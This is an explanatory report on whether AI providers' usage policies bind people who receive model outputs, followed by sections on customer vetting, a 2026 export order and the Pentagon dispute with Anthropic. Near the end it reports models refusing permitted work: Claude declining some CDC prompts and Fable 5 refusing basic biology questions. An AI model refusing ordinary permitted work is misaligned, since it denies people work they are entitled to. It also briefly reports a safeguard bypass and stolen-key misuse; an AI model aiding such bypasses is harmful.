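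## What contract, licence and copyright law can impose on outputs

Suppose the rejected applicant did get the software firm's files and sent them to the model provider. The provider could enforce its rules only against people bound by them, and some people who hold its outputs never accepted those rules.

Anthropic's usage policy covers people who submit inputs, not those who buy the outputs as data. OpenAI's broader ban on training substitute models with its outputs covers training examples as well as the labels, scores and rankings that developers use to correct a model's behaviour. It also applies to a customer who does this work for somebody else. OpenAI's reason is that training on its outputs can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. But the policy governs "your use of OpenAI services", and a stranger who obtains the text second-hand has not used those services. To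 bind that stranger, OpenAI would need a contract with them, a legal right in the text that holds against everyone, or a statute.

### Contracts and the people who accept them

American courts readily enforce online terms against people who had a fair chance to see them. Newman and Sawicki (2026) looked at 86 AI tools in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* and found that every provider attached such terms.

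Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, examine whether AI terms of use would hold up in court. They describe how the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sorts online terms. A user who clicks to accept the terms has a contract, but someone who merely visits a site that links to them does not. A notice beside the sign-in button, which ChatGPT has used, falls in between.

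A provider can usually hold its own customers to its policy. A contract ordinarily can't impose duties on people who haven't agreed to it, though it can give them rights, as the European data-transfer clauses do. For example, a property manager who subscribes to a screening product may have accepted only the software firm's terms. The provider's rules then bind the manager only if the firm copied them into those terms.

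A company's terms may sometimes not bind even its own customers. In 2024 a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim that Bright Data, a company that collects web data, had broken its terms by copying Facebook and Instagram posts that anyone could view without logging in. The same reasoning should protect someone who copies AI answers that a user has posted on a public page.

### Restrictions attached to the thing itself

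A provider might prefer to attach its rules to the output, so that they bind whoever holds it. Courts have long refused to let sellers do this with goods. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Impression Products bought used cartridges, then refilled and resold them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that selling a cartridge ended Lexmark's patent rights in it. Lexmark might still sue its customers for breaking their agreement, but it could not use its patents against Impression, which had not made that agreement.

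The Court had reached a similar result for books in 1908. A publisher had printed a notice inside a novel forbidding dealers to sell it for less than a dollar. Macy's sold it for 89 cents, and the Court ruled in Macy's favor.

These cases aren't an exact match, because they concern physical goods that a company has sold, and a model provider can argue that it supplies a service under a licence. But Lexmark had a patent and the publisher had a copyright, while a model provider may have no comparable right in a paragraph its model writes about a tenant.

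### Who owns an output

Copyright would solve much of the provider's problem, because a copyright owner can sue people who never agreed to a contract. Software developers rely on this when they release code under conditions. In 2008 a federal appeals court confirmed that someone who copies such code and ignores the conditions can infringe copyright. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI providers probably can't do the same with outputs.

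US copyright protects only what a human created. In 2023 the Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. A person who asks a model for a poem in the style of Shakespeare does not choose its rhymes, and so is not its author. A federal appeals court upheld the human-author rule in 2025. A user might hold some copyright if the prompt was unusually creative or if they reworked the output extensively, but that would give the provider no claim.

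Providers have also given away whatever rights they might have in outputs. OpenAI's business terms assign the customer "all our right, title, and interest, if any" in the output. Anthropic's 2024 consumer terms made a similar transfer only if the customer obeyed its rules, apparently so that Anthropic would keep the rights if the customer broke those rules. But the condition can't give Anthropic a copyright in output that copyright law doesn't protect.

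American law has no separate right in databases. The EU's protects substantial investment in collecting existing data, but not in creating new data. A tenant score is new data, and any claim would more naturally belong to the software firm that compiled the scores.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

Without a copyright, the provider has to rely on its contract. Copyright law can still block a contract claim, because Congress made it override, or pre-empt, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Contract claims arise under state law, so courts have had to decide when a promise not to copy something is too much like a copyright.

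The best precedent for providers is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold telephone listings on a disc, with a licence in the box that prohibited commercial use. Telephone numbers cannot be copyrighted, but when Zeidenberg bought the disc and resold the listings online, the Seventh Circuit enforced the licence. It reasoned that a copyright binds everyone while a contract binds only its parties, so the licence would not affect someone who found the disc in the street. The ruling therefore helps a provider enforce terms against its customers, but its reasoning depends on those terms not binding people who never agreed to them.

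Other courts are less willing to enforce contract terms that restrict copying. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, didn't own the lyrics but accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law overrode the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law already governs. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Sixth Circuit and perhaps the Ninth take the same approach.

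*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) takes a broader approach. Bright Data had collected public posts from the social network X and sold them. X had only a licence to display the posts, because its users kept any copyright. Judge William Alsup, in California, concluded that enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, even if the claims didn't exactly duplicate a copyright, because X would in effect be running a private copyright system over other people's writing. He therefore dismissed the claims about copying and selling posts. The claims about access to X's computers failed because X had not plausibly alleged that Bright Data harmed the computers.

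A provider that sued over copied outputs would be in much the same position as X. But the Alsup ruling is one trial judge's opinion, and other courts need not follow it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), an earlier draft of the article, acknowledges that no case had directly decided whether machine-made text falls within the area where copyright law has priority. It argues that the text probably does, because copyright law can override claims over facts, which don't originate with a human author either.

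The risk of pre-emption depends on the rule. OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to train competing models restricts the reuse of text, so it is vulnerable, and competition law may be another obstacle. A requirement that a person review each rental decision has little to do with copying, so it seems a good candidate for the narrow responsible-use terms that Henderson and Lemley think might survive. Even if it did survive, the provider could enforce it only against people who had accepted it.

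### What a provider could win

Companies can win contract cases of this kind. hiQ, an analytics firm that copied LinkedIn profiles, agreed to a $500,000 judgment in 2022 after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

A model provider that sues a customer for breaching its use terms would often struggle to show a loss, because contract damages compensate only the party that sues. If a property manager breaches the terms by rejecting tenants automatically, the applicants are harmed, but the provider still receives its usual fee. The provider could write a fixed sum for breach into the contract, but American courts won't enforce a sum that works as a penalty. It could also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the practice, though closing the account is quicker and cheaper.

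Providers have mostly enforced their rules by closing accounts. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. When unofficial copies of Meta's Llama model appeared online, Meta instead sent copyright takedown requests, but it gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests.

In early 2025 Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its use rules, although people had plainly used open image models to make sexual images of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that offered to make such images, under California's unfair competition law.

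No court seems to have ruled since then on whether a usage policy binds someone who only received outputs. A suit over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, would be the obvious test. A provider might hesitate to bring one, because if it lost, every competitor would learn that the clause is unenforceable.

### Claims that don't depend on owning the text

A provider's best contract claim is against the customer who released the outputs. It might also sue the recipient for inducing a breach, because a person who knows about a contract and deliberately gets one party to break it can owe the other party damages. If the data buyer knew the provider's terms forbade the sale and offered the software firm extra money to ignore them, the provider might have a case. A buyer that answered an advertisement and never saw the terms would not be liable for inducing a breach. X made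 a similar claim against Bright Data and lost, and Henderson and Lemley expect pre-emption to limit such claims generally.

Trade secret law can bind a third party who knows the information came from a breach of confidence. But an answer sent to a customer who has no duty to keep it confidential is hardly the provider's secret. The law also allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions. Henderson and Lemley are unsure whether distillation counts as reverse engineering.

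Fraud law helps when someone lied to get access, so a certification is more useful than a policy the user never read. A software firm that certifies it will not sell its scores, while already negotiating a sale, has lied, which is more serious than breaking a promise. Fraud law is less help against an innocent buyer, who did not lie.

The main federal law on computer access, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is poorly suited to enforcing limits on why people use a system. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Act, because it covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them and does not cover those who use valid access for an improper reason.

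The Act is more useful against people who use stolen credentials to access a provider's computers. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen customer keys to access OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud platform and make harmful images. But someone who receives a spreadsheet of model outputs by email has not accessed the provider's computers.

### Licences that travel with open models

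Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so that anyone can download and run it. These developers can't enforce rules by closing a user's account, so they have to set the rules in the licence. Responsible AI licences, for example, ban uses such as harassment and commonly contain a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who passes the model on to pass on the bans as well.

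McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, counted almost 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found that 12.1% had licences with use restrictions.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that these licences have much legal force. Copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because training sets them largely automatically and they serve a function, as a machine part does. The licence may then be only a contract with whoever clicked to accept it. People often repost models with the terms altered or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy may not have agreed to any terms.

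A website that hosts models can enforce a licence without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing. Hugging Face staff cited the custom licence of one of the model's components, which they read as ruling out political uses. But a host can remove only the copy on its own site.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) at Queen's University in Canada measured how often licences survive from dataset to model and from model to application. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, for programs that named any of 9,112 popular models. They kept only programs that ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment, which left about 136,000 software projects. They then grouped the licences by type and compared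 them at each step.

Researchers judged that 35.5% of the links from model to application broke the model's licence, compared with 17.5% of the links from dataset to model. When a model had a licence written for AI, the application kept a licence of that type in only 0.4% of cases. Most of the other applications built on these models had a permissive licence, which lets people use the code for nearly anything.

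These percentages measure missing licence labels and may overstate how many obligations were dropped. An application's licence normally covers its own code, and a program can fetch the model from Hugging Face, which still displays the original licence. Jewitt and colleagues counted a missing licence as a violation because AI licences commonly require applications to include the original terms. When they used the European Commission's licence-comparison rules, which take little account of AI licences, the violation rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2%. But someone who downloads one of these applications and reads only its licence won't learn what the model's developer has forbidden.

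*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, traced 232,270 complete chains from dataset through model to application. AI licences were kept in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. This is higher than the earlier figure of 0.4%, but the samples differ because this calculation left out chains with an undeclared licence. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has an AI licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence had dropped the AI licence.

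Copyleft licences, which require people to share their modified code on the same terms, survived 39% of the steps from model to application. Software companies have had tools for decades that warn them before they break a copyleft licence, but no comparable tool tracks a ban on surveillance from a model into an application. Better warnings might preserve many of the missing terms, since Jewitt and colleagues found that choosing a different licence would fix 86.4% of the conflicts at this step.

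A preserved licence would still not show whether anyone obeyed it. McDuff and colleagues, who built a tool for writing these licences, call the means of tracking adherence "severely lacking". A scanner can find a model inside a program, but it may not detect how people use the program.

### Private rules or statutes

Providers have decent reasons for making rules by contract. They can respond to a new kind of misuse within weeks, while a legislature may take years. They see requests that no regulator sees, and they don't need a judge's permission to close an account. Technical safeguards can't replace the rules entirely, because a phishing email may look exactly like an honest one.

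Henderson and Lemley nevertheless want statutes rather than companies to separate good uses from bad. They argue that private terms discourage honest research, restrict competition, and create something close to ownership where copyright law deliberately provides none. They also note that AI companies trained their models on material taken from others and now want to stop others from doing the same to them.

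Newman and Sawicki object to how companies set their terms. They cite a study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms, and they found that most AI providers can change their terms at any time. They want legislators to void some one-sided terms and, in some circumstances, penalise companies for using them. They mainly target clauses on copyright and lawsuits, but their objection also applies to a usage policy that changes without notice.

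Private rules also vary between companies. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five providers as of November 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI set requirements for high-stakes uses, but DeepSeek did not. If a rental office's software sends each screening request to the cheapest model, the rules that protect an applicant could therefore change without anyone in the office noticing.

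The case for a statute is strong for rental decisions, because the applicant has no contract with the model provider and the provider has little reason to sue a paying customer on her behalf. But the provider's power to cut off access is probably the best protection against forms of misuse that have only just appeared.

### Statutes in California and the EU

California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put a hidden mark identifying the content's origin in the images, video and audio their systems produce. If a provider licenses its system to another company, the contract must include a flow-down clause requiring that company to preserve the system's ability to add the mark. If the provider learns that the licensee has disabled this ability, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

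Henderson and Lemley treat the Act as an example of lawmakers relying too much on private licences. That seems a little harsh, because the licensee's duty to stop comes from the statute as well as the contract. The state could enforce it even if a court found that the provider owned no copyright in the system. However, the Act doesn't cover text, and these duties apply to companies that run the system, not to people who only receive its outputs.

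A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start date to August 2026. From January 2027, it also bars large online platforms from knowingly removing certain data about where content came from. These platforms often only receive a model's outputs, and the duty applies even if they have no contract with the model provider.

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. These include managing risks, keeping technical documentation, and designing the system so that people can oversee it. If the software firm turned a general-purpose AI system into a product that scored German applicants' ability to pay, it would probably take on these duties, whatever its contract said.

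Article 25 also gives legal effect to a usage policy that forbids turning a system into a high-risk one. The original provider must normally supply the new provider with information and technical access, but it is exempt if it has clearly stated this ban. Providers therefore have a reason to include the ban even if they never intend to enforce it.

Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to follow the instructions that come with it and to have competent people oversee it. A German landlord who ignored an instruction to review each score could therefore be breaking the law, even without a contract with the model provider. But the Act doesn't list rental decisions as such, so a product that judged tenants only on their references might fall outside these rules. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying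 them until as late as December 2027.

### The data buyer's position

The data buyer in the tenant-screening case did not accept any terms or break into a computer. The text it holds is probably not protected by copyright, and if it is, the provider is unlikely to own the copyright. The provider therefore has little basis for suing the buyer, unless the buyer knowingly persuaded the software firm to break its contract.

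The software firm is more exposed. Anthropic's policy forbids scoring people on their trustworthiness without notifying them or getting their consent. It also forbids compiling profiles of people for sale without their awareness and agreement, if this furthers a use the policy prohibits. A provider with similar rules could end the firm's access and might claim damages, but it would have no obvious right to make the buyer delete the spreadsheet.

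If the buyer used the scores and paragraphs to train its own tenant-scoring model, OpenAI's training ban might not apply to the firm that supplied them. The ban concerns alternatives to OpenAI's models and services, and a program that only ranks tenants is not a realistic substitute for ChatGPT. Anthropic bans using outputs to train any AI model, but the buyer never accepted that term.

California's Act doesn't cover the buyer's text. The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on companies that supply or use AI systems, and a company that only stores old scores does neither. It might have duties under the Act if it used those scores to build a screening product for European landlords.

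The laws most likely to bind the buyer today are US credit reporting law and European data protection law, which protect the applicants regardless of who owns the text. Neither would restrict the buyer if the spreadsheet contained computer code or advertising copy that didn't describe anyone. The buyer could then use it for almost anything that other laws didn't forbid.

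## How AI providers approve customers and purposes

A model provider may have no claim against the data buyer, but it can choose which customers to supply. It can ask who a customer is and what the model is for, and refuse anyone whose answers raise concerns. OpenAI once asked every developer about their purpose before launch. It stopped doing this in 2022, then reintroduced advance approval for a few kinds of customer in November 2026.

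### OpenAI's application review

In 2021 developers needed OpenAI's approval before publicly releasing a product built on its models. By late 2022 they filled out a registration form with a description of about two sentences and a link to a screen recording of the main features that ran under two minutes. They also had to send OpenAI an identifier for each end user, which presumably let the company tell apart requests from different people within the same account.

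On 25 October 2022 OpenAI began letting developers launch as soon as they had submitted the form, provided they followed its policies. A developer in the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process* called this "a sort of self-assessment". Two weeks later OpenAI stopped requiring registration. According to its policy changelog, it would instead monitor for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods". OpenAI gave no reason in the entry, but it released ChatGPT three weeks later, and its staff would have struggled to review a video of every product developers built after that.

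In application review, the provider checks a customer's stated purpose before the customer has any outputs to misuse. A reviewer of the tenant-screening product might have noticed that landlords could set it to reject people automatically, and withheld approval until the software firm removed the setting. But the reviewer would have relied on a video made by the firm, which could have restored the setting a week after approval. The video would also have shown nothing about the property manager, who is the one breaking the rule.

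Monitoring checks customers' requests for as long as they keep sending them, and it doesn't depend on customers being honest about their plans. It can catch someone asking for ransomware, but it does little about the property manager, whose requests look the same whether or not anyone reads the answers.

Banks ask what an account is for and then compare the answer with the payments. When OpenAI dropped registration, it lost the stated purpose it could have compared with a customer's requests. For example, if a software firm had registered a tool for summarising references, thousands of requests for pass-or-fail scores would have looked odd.

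Under a later version of OpenAI's policy, developers were responsible for how their users interacted with the company's technology. This is still broadly true for ordinary software firms, but OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists approval requirements for intermediaries that sell access to its models, and for national security and law enforcement uses.

### Checks on who the customer is

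Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves before using some of its most capable models through the API. One person shows a government identity document from a supported country, and the same document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. The organisation doesn't have to state a purpose. Once verified, it gets access to the extra models, and OpenAI monitors it as before. The 90-day limit makes it harder to open accounts in bulk, which is probably why it exists. The check shows only that someone with a genuine document was willing to vouch for the account, whereas a bank would also ask who owns the company.

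Anthropic pays more attention to ownership. In September 2025 it barred companies whose majority owners are in regions it doesn't serve, such as China. Its current wording took effect on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the rule covers any entity headquartered or incorporated in an unsupported region, and any entity that people or organisations there control or majority-own. Anthropic describes this as a clarification. The word "control" could matter a lot, because a founder can run a company with a minority of the shares.

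Customers accept this rule as part of the policy, and Anthropic can ask them to help verify their identity. Anthropic can close an account if it finds a breach, but breaches would often be hard to find. The US government no longer collects the names of American companies' owners, so a Delaware company with owners in Shanghai could pass as American until someone examined its ownership closely.

In April 2026 Anthropic also began asking some individual users for a photo identity document and a live selfie, which confirm the person's identity. Anthropic can still ban the person later for what they do with the account.

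Google's routine checks look lighter. Developers who use its Gemini models through the API accept terms that require them to be adults in a supported region, and the main evidence that they qualify is a Google account and, for paid use, billing details. Google relies more on monitoring and enforcement after it grants access. It says it keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days to look for abuse, and that it may contact the developer or limit or close the account.

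These checks establish roughly who has an account and where they are. The property manager in Ohio would pass all of them.

### Verified access to risky capabilities

Providers ask about purpose when a capability is dangerous but legitimate users badly need it. For example, a security tester and a criminal may both ask a model to find a flaw in a company's software and write code that exploits it. Refusing both makes the model much less useful for defence, so providers try to find out who is asking.

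OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. Approved users get fewer refusals on security work, but OpenAI still forbids them to steal data, make malware or test systems without authorisation, and it keeps monitoring them. Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 for professionals who do work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Applicants have to explain that work.

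Providers approve biology customers in a similar way, but the evidence is more about the institution than the person. In 2025 OpenAI announced special access for life-science organisations and said it would consider their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Anthropic has allowed for exempting vetted customers from some of the filters it introduced in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons. A university laboratory can document its safety committee and containment rooms, which gives it more evidence to offer than a freelance security tester has.

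These schemes are the closest thing providers have to credit reporting's certified purposes, because the applicant gives an identity and a reason and somebody checks both. They also share its main weakness. A real security firm can pass the check honestly, and one of its employees can still attack a system without permission. The employee's request for an exploit would look normal. A provider could ask for the system owner's written consent before each test, but testers would find this slow. The provider would also have to verify the consent, and AT&T's checks on phone locations failed at that step.

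Anthropic went further with Mythos, its most capable security model, and chose the customers itself. Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. Vetting a short list of customers is much easier than vetting everyone who signs up through a public page, but this approach is much less useful to those who aren't selected.

### An order to exclude foreign nationals

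On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic considered the problem minor and said other companies' models shared it.

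Anthropic shut off both models for everybody. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". So in June 2026 Anthropic could not separate its customers by nationality, at least not immediately. The statement leaves open whether it could do so with a few months' notice, though it could presumably demand a passport from every individual subscriber.

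Business accounts would be harder to check. Anthropic's region and ownership rules classify companies, and an American-owned company in Ohio may employ a Canadian engineer who shares an API key with everyone else. Anthropic would have to rely on each employer to certify its staff. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. For these organisations, the government was now in effect approving the employer rather than each individual. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

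Anthropic had by then added safeguards against the reported bypass. Nothing in its announcement suggests it had built a nationality check, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Some users then complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions. A limit on what the model would do seems to have replaced the limit on who could use it.

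The department's legal authority was doubtful. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer didn't receive the underlying technology. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that the department often sends private letters of this kind to chip exporters about particular buyers, but had never sent one this broad.

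In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for assessing users' nationality. Such controls would make a similar order less disruptive, but they would also mean collecting citizenship records on many people who use AI only for routine tasks.

### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

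A government agency can easily prove its identity, but its purposes are harder to prove because it may not be allowed to disclose them and no supplier can inspect a classified system without permission. A government can also punish a supplier in ways that a property manager can't.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement. Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security work, to the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) or to one of its main contractors. Contractors that hosted the model on their platforms agreed to a special usage policy. This policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations, but it forbade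 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an analyst had used Claude to sift the phone records of a million Americans, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

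In autumn 2025 the department demanded a new term letting it, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. This is a flow-down clause in reverse, since the final customer sets the terms and the whole supply chain has to accept them. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

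Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

The department mainly argued that elected officials and the law already limit the armed forces, and that a company adding its own limits gains what Hegseth called "veto power" over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael also said that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception, but an officer under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank aligned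 with the Trump administration, raises concern about the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital system "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Both arguments have some merit. A military that must plan around a supplier's rules has a good reason to buy from someone else. But Anthropic proposed fixed rules that both sides would know in advance, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in the chain of command. "Lawful" is also a weak limit if the law is out of date or the department's lawyers interpret it in secret.

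Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that it was essential to national security. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designations followed in early March under two different laws.

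Contractors had agreed to Anthropic's policy and brought Claude into the department's systems, and now they had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. One contractor also supplied part of the case against Anthropic. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation complained that the company's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor that supported the department's operations. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

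The episode is discouraging for anyone who wants providers to follow up on certifications. A provider that can't see how its model is used has to ask the intermediary. Here the provider apparently only asked, and the end user cited the question as a sign of hostility.

### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in San Francisco on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law behind this designation concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit that description. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

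She also noted that on 4 March, the day after the date on the designation, Michael told Amodei in a message about their draft contract that "we are very close here". That would be an unusual message to send to a suspected saboteur. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier, but blocked the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all commercial ties.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. That designation rested on a 2018 law, which defines supply chain risk to include acts that "manipulate" a system so as to "deny" its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read those words as not requiring bad intent, so Anthropic's reasons for acting did not matter.

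The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer had emphasized trust more and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

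The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes, and only the one in the San Francisco case mentions an adversary. But the differences between the statutes don't explain why one court saw punishment for speech and the other saw a reasonable judgment about security.

The worry about models refusing orders has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, and Anthropic had to fix the problem with its partners. But such refusals result from how a company trains a model, and the department can test each model before using it. A contract term could not have stopped a drone in mid-air, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

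Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive, intentionally subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply chain risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, makes the same complaint. They seem right about the consequence, since a provider that wants to sell to the Pentagon now has a reason to drop its limits or write them too loosely to enforce.

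Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted from three earlier cases that the court would probably grant it. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, but contractors can still use it for other work.

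### Other ways to deal with secret customers

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI would keep the models on cloud servers, run its own safeguards, and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Outsiders cannot judge who was right, but a provider that hosts its own model has at least a chance of noticing misuse.

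OpenAI's usage policy now generally requires the company's approval for national security and law enforcement uses, so an agency has to disclose something about its purpose before it starts. OpenAI can then approve or refuse the use and hold the agency to what it disclosed, much as it once could with every customer through application review. OpenAI has not published how many requests it has approved or refused. The Pentagon insists on being allowed any lawful use, which may leave OpenAI little room to refuse it specific uses.

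In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency. The *Guardian*, with two partner publications in Israel, had reported in August that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier review, which the company described in May, had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. After the article, Microsoft opened another review and found support for parts of the report before it disabled the services.

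Microsoft relied on its own business records, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands, and said it had not looked at the customer's content. These records were better evidence than a certification because the unit hadn't prepared them for inspection. But Microsoft had held them all along and examined them properly only after journalists told it what to look for. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

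Microsoft ran the servers and could switch services off, whereas Anthropic had handed over a finished model. Microsoft was also dealing with a foreign government. An American company that disabled services to the Pentagon in the same way would probably fit the appeals court's definition of a supply chain risk.

US credit reporting law handles secret customers more neatly. Normally a reseller must name each end user to the credit reporting agency that originally supplied the report. An exception that Congress added in 1997 forbids the reseller from naming a federal agency that is deciding whether someone may see classified information. To qualify, the federal agency must certify in writing that secrecy is necessary to protect classified information or the safety of its employees, its contractors, or people it is vetting for either role. A matching exception can keep the agency's name off the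 list of recipients that consumers see when they request their files, if the head of the agency makes a written finding.

The exception covers only one purpose, and the reseller still knows who the customer is. As worded, it hides only the end user's identity, so the original agency should still learn the purpose. A model provider could offer an intelligence service something similar, in which a cleared contractor keeps the customer's name and passes a certified purpose to the provider. Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon was almost the opposite, since Anthropic knew who the customer was but nothing about what the customer was doing.

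The credit reporting exception also works because Congress defined the permitted purpose and the agency accepts that definition. No statute lists what the Pentagon may do with a language model, so the parties had to negotiate the purposes themselves, and they failed to agree.

### Bans and appeals

For ordinary customers, enforcement mostly means closing accounts. Anthropic reported that it banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It received about 52,000 appeals and reversed around 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed.

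A low reversal rate might mean that Anthropic rarely makes mistakes, that its reviewers seldom change their minds, or that people with good cases don't appeal because opening a new account is easier. Fewer than 4% of the banned accounts led to an appeal, and the totals can't show how many of the others belonged to innocent users.

*OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (Bai, 2023) describes the appeal route that OpenAI has had since November 2023. OpenAI's threat reports focus on individual cases, such as fraud rings and covert propaganda. In October 2025 the company said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network may be a handful of accounts or several hundred, so this count can't be compared with Anthropic's total.

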